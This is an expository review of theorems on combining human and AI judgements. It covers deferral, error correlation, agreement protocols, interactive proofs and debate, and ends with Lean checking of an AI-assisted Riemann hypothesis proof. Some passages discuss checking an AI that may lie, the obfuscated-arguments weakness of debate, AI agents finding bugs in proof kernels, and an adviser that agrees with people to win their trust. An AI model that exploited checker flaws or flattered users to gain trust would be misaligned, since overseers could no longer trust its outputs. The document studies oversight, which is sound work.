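Pak and colleagues cite the "lumberjack effect" as an example of what is now uncertain. In this effect, more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. All of the evidence for it comes from trained operators in bounded domains. The effect might be stronger among people who could never have done the task themselves. It might also take a different form, since these people have no earlier standard of performance to fall back to.

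The argument does not refute the older theories, and Pak and colleagues leave open whether the effects those theories describe persist, grow or change. It also applies more to some cases than to others. The air traffic controller is still a trained operator in a bounded domain, so the research on pilots probably remains a fair guide to what happens when the routing AI breaks down. The tenant's case needs new experiments, ideally ones in which the AI's answer is sometimes wrong and participants have to discover the errors themselves.

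## Theorems on combining human and AI judgements

Computer scientists and statisticians have used theorems to study how much a human and an AI could gain from working together in a well-organised way. They treat the two as sources of answers, each with its own pattern of errors, and work out what any rule for combining the answers could achieve. Observing people work with machines can show what goes wrong between them, but not how large this gain could be.

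Take a radiologist and an AI that each judge whether a scan shows a fracture. The radiologist is right on 80% of scans. (The figures for this pair are invented.)

### The deferral identity and the ceiling

Under a deferral rule, the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI alone on the scans that stay with the AI, so any gain must come from the scans that go to the radiologist:

*gain over the AI alone = share of cases given to the human × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)*

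This identity holds for every deferral rule, however the two parties reach their answers. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of all scans but only 60% of those with metal implants, and the radiologist is right on 80% of the implant scans. If 4% of scans show implants, giving those to the radiologist raises overall accuracy by 0.04 × 20, or 0.8 percentage points. The theorem of Campagner and colleagues covers the special case where the human is given the cases in which they overrule the AI.

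A rule that picks either the human's or the AI's answer must fail when both are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed the probability that at least one is right. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including five that both get wrong. Picking the right answer whenever one of them has it would give 20 right answers, compared with 12 for the AI alone. The human and the AI can get the other five right only if they work out an answer that neither began with, which is a subject for theories of dialogue.

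The table below applies both results to the radiologist. If the radiologist's and the AI's errors are independent, the radiologist misreads 20% of the scans the AI gets wrong, the same rate as on other scans. If their errors are correlated, the rate is 60%, because some fractures are hard for both to detect. The last two columns add an imperfect warning system that sends the radiologist 80% of the AI's errors and 5% of its correct answers.

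| AI alone | Ceiling, independent errors | Ceiling, correlated errors | Gain with warnings, independent errors | Gain with warnings, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 88% | +12 points | +6 points |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | +2.25 points | +0.75 points |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | −0.35 points | −0.65 points |

The bottom row shows how a good warning system can do harm. In 10,000 scans, the AI makes 100 errors. The system sends the radiologist 80 of them, plus 495 scans that the AI got right. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the radiologist gets 460 of these 575 scans right, 35 fewer than the AI did.

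The ceiling is above the AI's accuracy in every row, so the radiologist could always help in principle, but the right scans are hard to find. A radiologist who is right on 80% of the scans in some group improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong on more than 20% of them. If the AI is 95% accurate overall, such a group must be smaller than 25% of all scans. At 99%, it must be smaller than 5%, and it must contain most of the AI's errors for the radiologist to help much.

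### Accuracy that varies between kinds of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study what must be true of the human and the AI for a gain to be possible. They sort cases into kinds and give the human and the AI each an average loss, or size of error, for each kind. They assume that the pair's loss on a kind of case depends only on these two losses and lies between them, which makes it a weighted average of the two. The weight on the human can differ from one kind to the next.

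Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if each party's loss is the same for every kind of case, or if the human gets the same weight for every kind. It is also impossible if one party does at least as well as the other on every kind, because an average of two losses cannot be lower than the smaller loss.

Their worked example is about grading the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. A doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and an AI by 0.5. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and the pair puts three-quarters of the weight on whichever party is better for that kind:

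| | Doctor's error on each kind | AI's error on each kind | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Large differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |
| One kind harder for both | 1.48 and 0.02 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average and the AI's average stay the same from row to row, but the pair beats the AI only in the last two rows, where their strengths differ more. The last row shows that complementarity is possible even when both struggle with the same patients. In general, for the pair to beat the AI, the weight on the human has to rise where the AI is relatively weak, and by enough to make up for the human's larger average error. This is the deferral identity with partial weights instead of a choice between the two.

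Donahue and colleagues also show that a pair with complementarity cannot improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. That would require the AI to be better than the human on every kind, which rules out complementarity. In the second row, the error for patients of the second kind rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. If these patients all belong to one ethnic group, the hospital has lowered its average error while raising the error for that group.

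The impossibility results make the strong assumption that the pair's loss lies between its members' separate losses. If one valuer's estimate for a house is £10,000 too high and another's is £10,000 too low, their average is exactly right. Pairs that average numerical estimates can therefore beat both members on the same kind of case, and the results do not cover them. The results apply best where the pair must choose between two answers.

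Whether one party is "never worse" also depends on how finely someone sorts the cases. An AI could be better on every kind of scan a hospital records and still miss exceptions like Meehl's broken leg.

### Error correlation against the accuracy gap

A weaker partner can be useful if it makes different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how different the mistakes need to be. They asked 145 people to identify the objects in distorted photographs, such as a bear or an oven, and to rate their confidence. Five image-recognition networks did the same task. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

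The model gives each party a strength *a*, which is how far its evidence tends to favour the right answer relative to random variation. It also gives each pair a correlation *ρ* between the two parties' random variation. The best combination of a human and a machine then has a squared strength of

(*a*_H² + *a*_M² − 2*ρ* *a*_H *a*_M) / (1 − *ρ*²),

compared with 2*a*_M² / (1 + *ρ*_MM) for two equally strong machines. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. Mixed pairs therefore had an advantage, because their members shared fewer errors.

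A large gap in accuracy cancels that advantage. Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences. Their data roughly match an error correlation of 0.33 between human and machine and 0.71 between two machines. At those values, their formulas imply that the human's evidence must be about 72% as strong as the machine's for a human to be a better partner than a second machine. If human and machine errors were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough.

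Complementarity is a different test because it compares the pair with a single AI, and the human does better by that standard. Subtracting *a*_M² from the first formula leaves a gain of (*a*_H − *ρa*_M)² / (1 − *ρ*²). This is positive unless *a*_H equals *ρa*_M exactly, so even a very weak human almost always adds something. Correlation can even help if the human is weak enough. A poor judge whose errors resemble the AI's can reveal those errors, just as a second microphone that picks up only the hum in a room lets an engineer subtract the hum from a recording.

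These gains depend on knowing the strengths and correlations and weighting the evidence accordingly. The statistical model did this from data, but a radiologist would not be expected to do it mentally. The study also used image classifiers that are now well out of date, so the correlations it measured may not hold for current AI.

### The information criterion

A more basic question is whether the human's judgement contains anything that the AI's information does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this into a statistical test. Let *X* be the information available to the AI, *Y* the true outcome and *Ŷ* the human's judgement. The human adds nothing if

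*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

which means that once *X* is known, the human's judgement is of no further help in predicting the outcome. If this fails, the human could add value to any algorithm that uses *X*, even a far more accurate one.

They applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score uses nine items, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The doctors were right 55% of the time, largely because they admitted nearly everyone who might be in danger.

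The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items, and calculated the effect of swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. Swapping would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. The doctors evidently knew something that the nine items left out. It may have been whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but are not part of the score.

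#### An AI that sees everything the human sees

Now suppose an AI has all the information the radiologist uses and draws every conclusion that the information supports. The radiologist's judgement then contains only information the AI already has, plus noise from tiredness or mood. Neither adds information about the fracture, so no way of combining the two judgements can be more accurate than the AI alone. This is the clearest limit on complementarity in the literature, but it applies only if the AI has complete information and uses it perfectly.

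In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a given class can tell apart. They prove that if human judgement correlates with the outcome within such a group, a simple formula based on that judgement predicts the group's outcomes better than any algorithm in the class. The formula reduces squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus a small allowance for how far the group falls short of being indistinguishable to the algorithms.

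One experiment compared how well radiologists and eight leading algorithms could detect a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms gave a positive answer for the same 148 patients, but the radiologists could pick out some of the healthy people in this group. The radiologists also saw only the X-rays, so the algorithms must have missed something in the images that a better algorithm might find.

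The example also shows that informative judgement is not always worth following. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but also cleared 17 who were ill. Switching from the algorithms to this radiologist would have gained one correct answer. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence, because it lowers the chance of illness from 72% for the whole group to 49% for those the radiologist cleared, which might justify a second scan.

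#### Which human information could stay private

More capable AI will tend to make better use of the information it has, but it will still lack some of the information people have unless someone supplies the data. A doctor at the bedside still sees and hears things that are not in the records, and college advisers may be in a similar position. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapted the test to college advisers to find out whether their actions predict students' outcomes in ways that administrative data cannot explain.

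Much of this information could reach an AI through cameras, microphones and better records, but some of it is likely to stay out of reach for longer. People tell a doctor things in confidence that they would not say to a recording device, and a local nurse may know that a patient's daughter has just moved away. A patient's wishes are a special case, because the patient may still be deciding.

Private information is a reason to consult the person who has it, but that person need not make the decision. The doctor could tell the AI about the blood thinners and let it work out the risk. The human would then only be supplying information, and the criterion alone does not justify a larger role.

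### Combining judgements without a track record

The calculations so far assume that someone knows how the two parties' judgements relate to each other and to the truth. Often nobody does, especially when the AI is new. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that having each party state its confidence is not enough to replace this knowledge, even when the stated confidence is perfectly honest.

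The theorem assumes that both parties are calibrated, so that of all the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. A collaboration rule takes the two probabilities and returns a yes or a no. A rule counts as reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party. Even this very weak requirement is met only by rules that essentially always follow the same party.

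A small example shows why. A clinic has 12 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% |
| 7 | Healthy | 0% | 30% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are. The AI gives ten patients a 30% chance, and three of them are ill. Of the clinic's 12 patients, the doctor alone gets ten right and the AI alone gets nine. Suppose the clinic follows whichever of them is more confident, meaning the one whose probability is further from 50%. It then follows the AI on the three ill patients and gets nine right. In a second clinic the roles are reversed, so the doctor gets nine right, the AI gets ten, and the clinic again gets nine by following the more confident one. Over all 24 patients, the doctor and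 the AI each get 19 right alone, while the clinics get 18. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 18 correct answers.

The general proof uses the same construction. If a rule does not always follow the same party, there is some combination of probabilities for each party at which the rule goes against it. Peng and colleagues build a setting around each of these combinations in which the rule does worse than the party it went against and no better than the other. Pooling the two settings gives one in which the rule does worse than both parties.

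The one exception is a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It is always right, so following it is safe. Following a party that is 95% sure is not, because it may be wrong in most of the cases where the other disagrees. This suggests an arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only when certain, as tennis umpires do when they leave line calls to a machine. With a very capable AI, the person would be the one who steps in. That works only if people are always right when they say they are certain, which is a demanding condition.

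The theorem shows that averaging and following the more confident party can each fail, not that they usually do, and it covers only accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse party.

#### When the AI's quality is uncertain

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a forecaster who can see how the AI's forecasts compare with their own but does not know how accurate the AI's are. The forecaster wants a rule for using the AI's forecasts that is sure to do better than ignoring them. The standard is augmentation, since the comparison is with the human alone.

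If the forecaster knew the AI's quality, any new information in its forecasts would help. Otherwise, whether the forecasts help depends on how the AI's errors correlate with the forecaster's own. Suppose the forecaster expects inflation of 3% and the AI says 4%. If their errors tend to go in opposite directions, the AI's higher forecast is good evidence that 3% is too low. If they tend to make the same errors, the AI's figure may be high only because both forecasts are too high, so the forecaster doesn't know whether to raise or lower the 3% estimate.

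Byun and Wilder prove that negatively correlated errors guarantee an improvement, provided the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. With positively correlated errors, and squared error as the measure, they give an exact condition. Let *δ* be the lowest covariance with the truth that the AI might have, and *γ* the highest covariance between the two parties' errors. A guaranteed improvement exists only if

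*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is error).

For an accurate forecaster, that share is small, so even a slight overlap in errors rules out a guarantee. The same mathematics applies to a very accurate AI that receives advice from a person of unknown quality. The AI can safely use the advice only if it and the person share almost no errors.

One study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced, on two sets of forecasts. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The study then tried several prompts designed to make the AI's errors differ from the human's. The correlation changed from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning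 about the social science experiments.

With the contrarian prompt, the robust combination had 6% less error than the best use of the human forecasts alone, compared with 3% with the ordinary prompt. This was even though the contrarian prompt raised the error of the AI's own forecasts by 23%. The gain is small and comes from one prompt on one set of experiments, but it shows that a less accurate AI can do more to improve human forecasts.

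### Learning to defer

The way round the No Free Lunch theorem is to collect a track record for the pair. In "learning to defer", developers train a system on cases for which they have the human's answer and the true outcome. The system estimates who is more likely to be right on a new case with features *x*, and gives the case to the human when

P(human right | *x*) > P(AI right | *x*).

The deferral identity implies that this is the best rule a system can follow using *x* alone. Developers can also train the AI together with the deferral rule. The AI then need not do well on cases that will go to the human, and can specialise in the rest. Later versions choose among several experts, and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* describes one that selects a subset of relevant experts for each case.

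The data become harder to collect as the AI improves. To see 100 of the AI's errors, developers need about 500 cases at 80% accuracy, 2,000 at 95% and 10,000 at 99%, each with a human answer and a verified outcome. A new model may make errors on different cases, so much of the earlier data may no longer apply.

Private information causes a further problem. A system that assigns a scan before the radiologist has looked at the patient cannot use what only the radiologist would notice. It can learn that radiologists do better on scans with implants, but not that this patient has just mentioned an old injury. To use such knowledge, the human has to see the case first and be able to override the AI, which loses much of the time that deferral was meant to save.

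### Training a less accurate but more complementary AI

Learning to defer assumes that the AI can make the final decision on some cases. More often the AI only gives advice, and the person decides whether to take it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that the most accurate AI may be the wrong one to train in that setting.

In a simple model of human trust in AI, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with their confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

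Invented numbers show the effect. A person feels confident on 60% of yes-or-no questions and is right on 90% of those, but is right on only 60% of the others. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, the model gives these results:

| AI adviser | Accuracy of its advice | How often the person follows it when unsure | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of "confident" questions and 75% of the others | 84% | 82% | 83% |
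| Right on 60% of "confident" questions and 90% of the others | 72% | 58% | 85% |
| Copies the person on "confident" questions, right on 90% of the others | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Right on 99% of all questions | 99% | 89% | 92% |

The adviser in the second row is 12 points less accurate than the one in the first, but the team does better because this adviser is accurate where the person needs help. It still loses the person's trust by contradicting them elsewhere. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that a single model generally faces this trade-off between complementing people and agreeing with them. Their solution, which resembles the third row, is to train one model to agree with the person and another to correct them, then show the answer from whichever model is more confident.

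In image recognition tests, this approach raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI trained for its own accuracy, and by up to 6% over a single model trained for team accuracy. Both component models were less accurate than the standard AI. The benchmark used records of people's accuracy and confidence, so the result still needs to be confirmed with people who actually respond to the advice.

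The case for sacrificing accuracy is strongest when a model has limited capacity and must be poor at something, so it weakens as AI becomes more capable. The AI in the bottom row has no such limit, and its team does best. But that team still scores seven points below the AI alone, because the person ignores the advice when confident and accepts only part of it otherwise. No adviser could bring this team above 94%, because the person is confidently wrong on 6% of all questions.

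The remedy is also uncomfortable, because an AI that agrees with people to earn their trust withholds corrections it might be able to make. A hospital that used one would have to decide whether to tell its doctors that the AI does this.

### More than two parties

Real decisions often involve several people and several AI systems. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, by Andrea Ferrario, represents such a process as a tree. Each leaf is one party's prediction, and each branching point combines two predictions into one, until only one remains. For example, a nurse and a doctor might agree on an estimate and then combine it with an AI's.

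If every step takes a weighted average, the order in which judgements are combined matters only if it changes the final weights. Suppose the nurse and doctor count equally, and their joint estimate counts as much as the AI's. The final weights are then a quarter each for the nurse and doctor and a half for the AI. The result is the same if the doctor and AI combine first, with weights of one-third and two-thirds, and the nurse's estimate then gets a weight of a quarter. The order can also matter if people change their views along the way, which the model leaves out.

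The usual standard requires the team to beat only the party with the lowest average error. Ferrario uses a stricter one, under which the team's average error must be lower than the average error of the best individual answer in each case. A rule that selects one party's answer can never meet this standard. Averaging can meet it for numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For probabilities on yes-or-no questions, Ferrario proves that, at least under common measures of error, no rule can meet it if the rule's output always lies between its inputs.

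The team can avoid this problem by being more confident than any of its members. If a doctor and an AI start from even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, the correct joint probability is about 84%, but if they used the same evidence, it remains 70%. So the team still needs to know how much its members' evidence overlaps.

This matters most for copies of the same AI. If a thousand copies always give the same answer, the group can be no more accurate than one copy. Different models can share errors too. The eight X-ray algorithms, for example, all gave false positives for the same 42 people. A less accurate person who makes different errors may improve such a group more than another AI would.

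## Theorems on dialogue with a more capable partner and on checking its work

The theorems on combining judgements treat each party's answer as fixed. But a doctor and an AI can also reply to each other and change their minds, and two groups of theorems cover such exchanges, even when one party is much more capable. Agreement theorems assume that the partners honestly report what they believe. Theorems on checking drop that assumption and show what a person with limited abilities can learn by questioning a far more powerful machine.

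### Why perfect reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about disagreement. Suppose two parties start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world (a "common prior"), then receive different information and update their probabilities perfectly. If each knows the other's resulting probability for some event, knows that the other knows, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither party knows the other's evidence.

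They can reach that point by repeatedly announcing their estimates. Suppose a doctor and an AI are discussing a patient who is equally likely to be any of nine, numbered 1 to 9. Only patients 3 and 4 are ill. The doctor knows only the patient's ward, which holds patients 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The AI knows only the patient's blood group. Patients 1–4 have one blood group, patients 5–8 have another, and patient 9 has a third. The patient is in fact number 1.

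1. The doctor gives a one-in-three chance of illness. This rules out the third ward, where nobody is ill.
2. The AI gives a one-in-two chance, so the doctor can infer that the patient is one of 1–4.
3. The doctor gives one in three again. With a patient from the second ward, the doctor would now have known it was number 4 and answered 100%, so the AI can rule that patient out.
4. The AI gives one in three, and they agree.

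The doctor gave the same answer twice, but the AI still learned something new from the second. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that an exchange like this always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

*The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two parties need to exchange only about 1/(*δε*²) messages for their estimates to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, and that two bits per message are enough. Aaronson had initially conjectured that agreement could take extremely long. The bound does not depend on how much either party knows, so it is the same for a doctor talking to an AI with far more information as for two doctors.

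If the doctor and the AI are perfect reasoners, and the AI replies to the doctor's estimate of 5% with 90%, the AI should expect the doctor's next estimate to be 90% on average. But the clinicians reading electrocardiograms usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

The difficulty is computational, because if 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe the world, each party needs a prior over 2^10,000 states. Aaronson also devised a version for parties with limited computing power. They must be able to calculate the quantity under discussion for any given state, and to draw random samples from the states that either party might consider possible. For a doctor, the second would mean imagining what the AI might know. The number of these calculations and samples grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶), and that expression equals a billion if the aim is to agree within ten percentage points nine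 times out of ten. Aaronson concedes that this is impractical.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, require much less of each party. Their doctor and AI discuss a long series of patients and learn the outcome of each case afterwards. Each party's replies must be right on average, given the estimate being answered, a condition the paper calls "conversation calibration". For example, the doctor meets it if 60% of patients recovered in the cases where the AI gave an 80% chance of recovery and the doctor replied with 60%.

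A reply that meets this condition has a lower average squared error than the estimate before it, by exactly the average squared difference between the two. Each substantial disagreement therefore reduces the error, and because the error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, the number of such disagreements is limited. The parties come within *ε* of each other in at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds in all but a fraction *δ* of cases, much as Aaronson's perfect reasoners do. To agree within ten percentage points in 90% of cases, they need at most 1,000 rounds. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit at the same settings is 100.

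Collina and colleagues provide an efficient method that makes any predictive model meet the calibration condition, whoever it talks to. A hospital could check from its records that the model meets the condition, without knowing how the model works. On average, each of the AI's replies is then at least as accurate as the doctor's estimate before it. But the final estimate is guaranteed to beat the AI's first one only if the doctor is calibrated too. If both give estimates to the nearest 10%, there are 121 combinations of AI estimate and doctor's reply, and the doctor must be right on average in every combination that occurs.

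Repeating a calibrated AI's latest estimate is an easy way to pass this test, but the conversation then ends at once without improving the estimate. The protocol improves on the AI only when the doctor contributes something the AI's estimate left out, such as how the patient reacts to touch. As AI gets better, more of these conversations will probably be short.

### Agreement without accuracy

Two parties can also agree while both are badly informed. Suppose a drug causes a reaction only in patients who carry a certain gene or drink heavily, but not both. Half of patients carry the gene, and half drink heavily, independently of each other. For a given patient, the AI knows only whether they carry the gene, and the doctor knows only whether they drink heavily. Each gives a 50% chance of a reaction, so they agree immediately, although together they have enough information to be certain.

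*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, one party's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's, whereas in the drug example it is worth more. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that, under this condition, about 1/*ε*³ bits of conversation are enough to bring both parties within *ε* of what they would conclude by pooling everything they know.

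*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that this condition holds only if the parties could have found a good action by exchanging a small, fixed number of bits. In harder problems, the value of reaching agreement falls exponentially with the number of bits the parties would need. So a doctor and an AI could agree on a poor treatment when the case for a better one is long and depends on details from both of them.

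### Agreement on many objectives

A person and an AI may need to agree on much more than one probability. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* parties who must agree on *M* separate objectives and need not start from a common prior. Nayebi's lower bound is that, in the worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

*MN*² log(1/*ε*)

bits, whatever method they use. The proof uses an example in which each party holds a private number for every objective, and everyone must agree on the total. Intelligence is no help, because nobody can deduce a number that only someone else knows.

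The factor *N*² looks too large for this example. One party could collect all the numbers and send back the total, which takes about 2*N* messages instead of an exchange between every pair. The growth with *M* is better supported, because each objective has its own set of numbers. If people's wishes in a million situations were unrelated, even a brilliant AI would need roughly a million answers from them. Wishes usually are related, which is the main reason to hope that an AI could learn them from far fewer answers.

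Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement. For two parties and one objective, its number of messages can grow in proportion to the number of possible states, and a task involving 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. A better protocol might need fewer messages.

### Interactive proofs

All these results assume that the AI honestly reports its estimates. A person who doubts that can still check its work, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and confirm that they give a particular 600-digit number, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product.

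Computer scientists built the theory of interactive proofs on this asymmetry. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power but may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

Suppose an AI claims that two networks of points and lines are truly different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Trying every relabelling is hopeless, since even 30 points have about 10³² of them. The verifier can do this instead:

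1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the networks.
2. Shuffle the labels on its points at random and show the AI the result.
3. Ask which of the two networks it came from, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks differ, a powerful enough AI always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, shuffled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so the AI has to guess and is right half the time. A false claim goes undetected after *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

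A more capable AI is no better at cheating, because it would need to know how the coin landed and can't learn that from the network. The coin has to be real, since people are bad at choosing at random and an AI that could predict their choices would pass every round.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that an interactive proof lets a verifier with limited time check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. Both limits grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nayebi points out that the theorem no longer applies if checking the answer involves human judgements that nobody can write out as a computation.

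### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning, which gives it a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose debater A gives a total for a ledger with 1,048,576 entries, and debater B disputes it. A must then give a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original figure. If the original was wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong, and B picks a half whose total is wrong. They keep halving, and after 20 rounds only one entry is left, which the judge looks up. The judge has done 20 additions and read one entry, but without B would have had to read the whole ledger.

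The same method works on arguments too large for anyone to write down. A debate with 100 rounds and two choices in each has about 10³⁰ possible endings, but the judge only has to consider one. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class covered by the theorem on interactive proofs. A judge who reads one written argument and hears no opponent is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think NP is smaller than PSPACE. The small question left at the end of a debate can also be a matter of human judgement.

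#### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In the ledger example, B has to know which half is wrong. Suppose instead that A argues that a 600-digit number is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of A's 1,000 claims is false. B can tell that the number is not prime by using quick tests that don't require finding a factor. But B can't find the factor, so has to guess which range to challenge and will almost certainly lose.

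*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this general difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. One debater breaks a question into parts so that the answer to one part is wrong, but neither debater can feasibly work out which one. In the prime number example, B could show the judge the quick test, but a complicated argument about medicine or policy may have no such shortcut.

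One reply, called doubly efficient debate, restricts the kinds of argument allowed. As Nayebi describes it, the honest debater must be able to work efficiently, and there must be a record of the work that a person could check in a reasonable time. A would have to support its claim with every step of a quick test for primes, and B could rerun the test and point to the first wrong step. Under this restriction, debate can no longer support an answer that an AI reached efficiently but cannot back up with a record that people could check.

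In prover-estimator debate, B only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, which is easier than finding the false one. In the example, B would give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. To beat these estimates, A would have to point to the range with the factor, which A can't find either. A's argument fails because it requires that no range contains a factor, while B's estimates imply that one does on average. The guarantee for honest debaters covers only answers with a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities, and some true answers may not have one.

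### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of checking

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how well people can check work they could never read. The checking method was simpler than an interactive proof or a debate because the code contained the whole argument and nobody had to question Claude.

Lean, the language of the proof, splits the checking between two programs. A large program translates what a mathematician or an AI has written into elementary logical steps, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks each step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a business's accounts balance without knowing the business. The kernel should catch any mistake the larger program makes, so people can accept the 17 million lines without having to trust Claude or Alpöge.

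ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for about six weeks. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms. The checking was much faster than the work on the proof. One independent kernel checked everything in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64.

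Human referees struggled to check Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, 12 referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 years of human work.

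#### Checking the checker

A kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them, including in Lean's own kernel, which needed repairs in August 2026. A more capable AI might therefore find a flaw in a proof checker that people had missed, whereas the network protocol's error probability is the same for every prover.

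Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. One kernel, con-leche, has a proof that it can accept only statements consistent with standard set theory. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and several kernels by other programmers also accepted Claude's Riemann proof, so the result does not rest only on Claude checking its own work. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

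#### Choosing and reading the statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people must still decide whether that is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that statement could pass, so the mistake would soon come to light, but a misstatement that was true and much easier to prove would be more dangerous because its proof would pass.

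The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, defines it in one line using existing definitions. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib.

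Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the work came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

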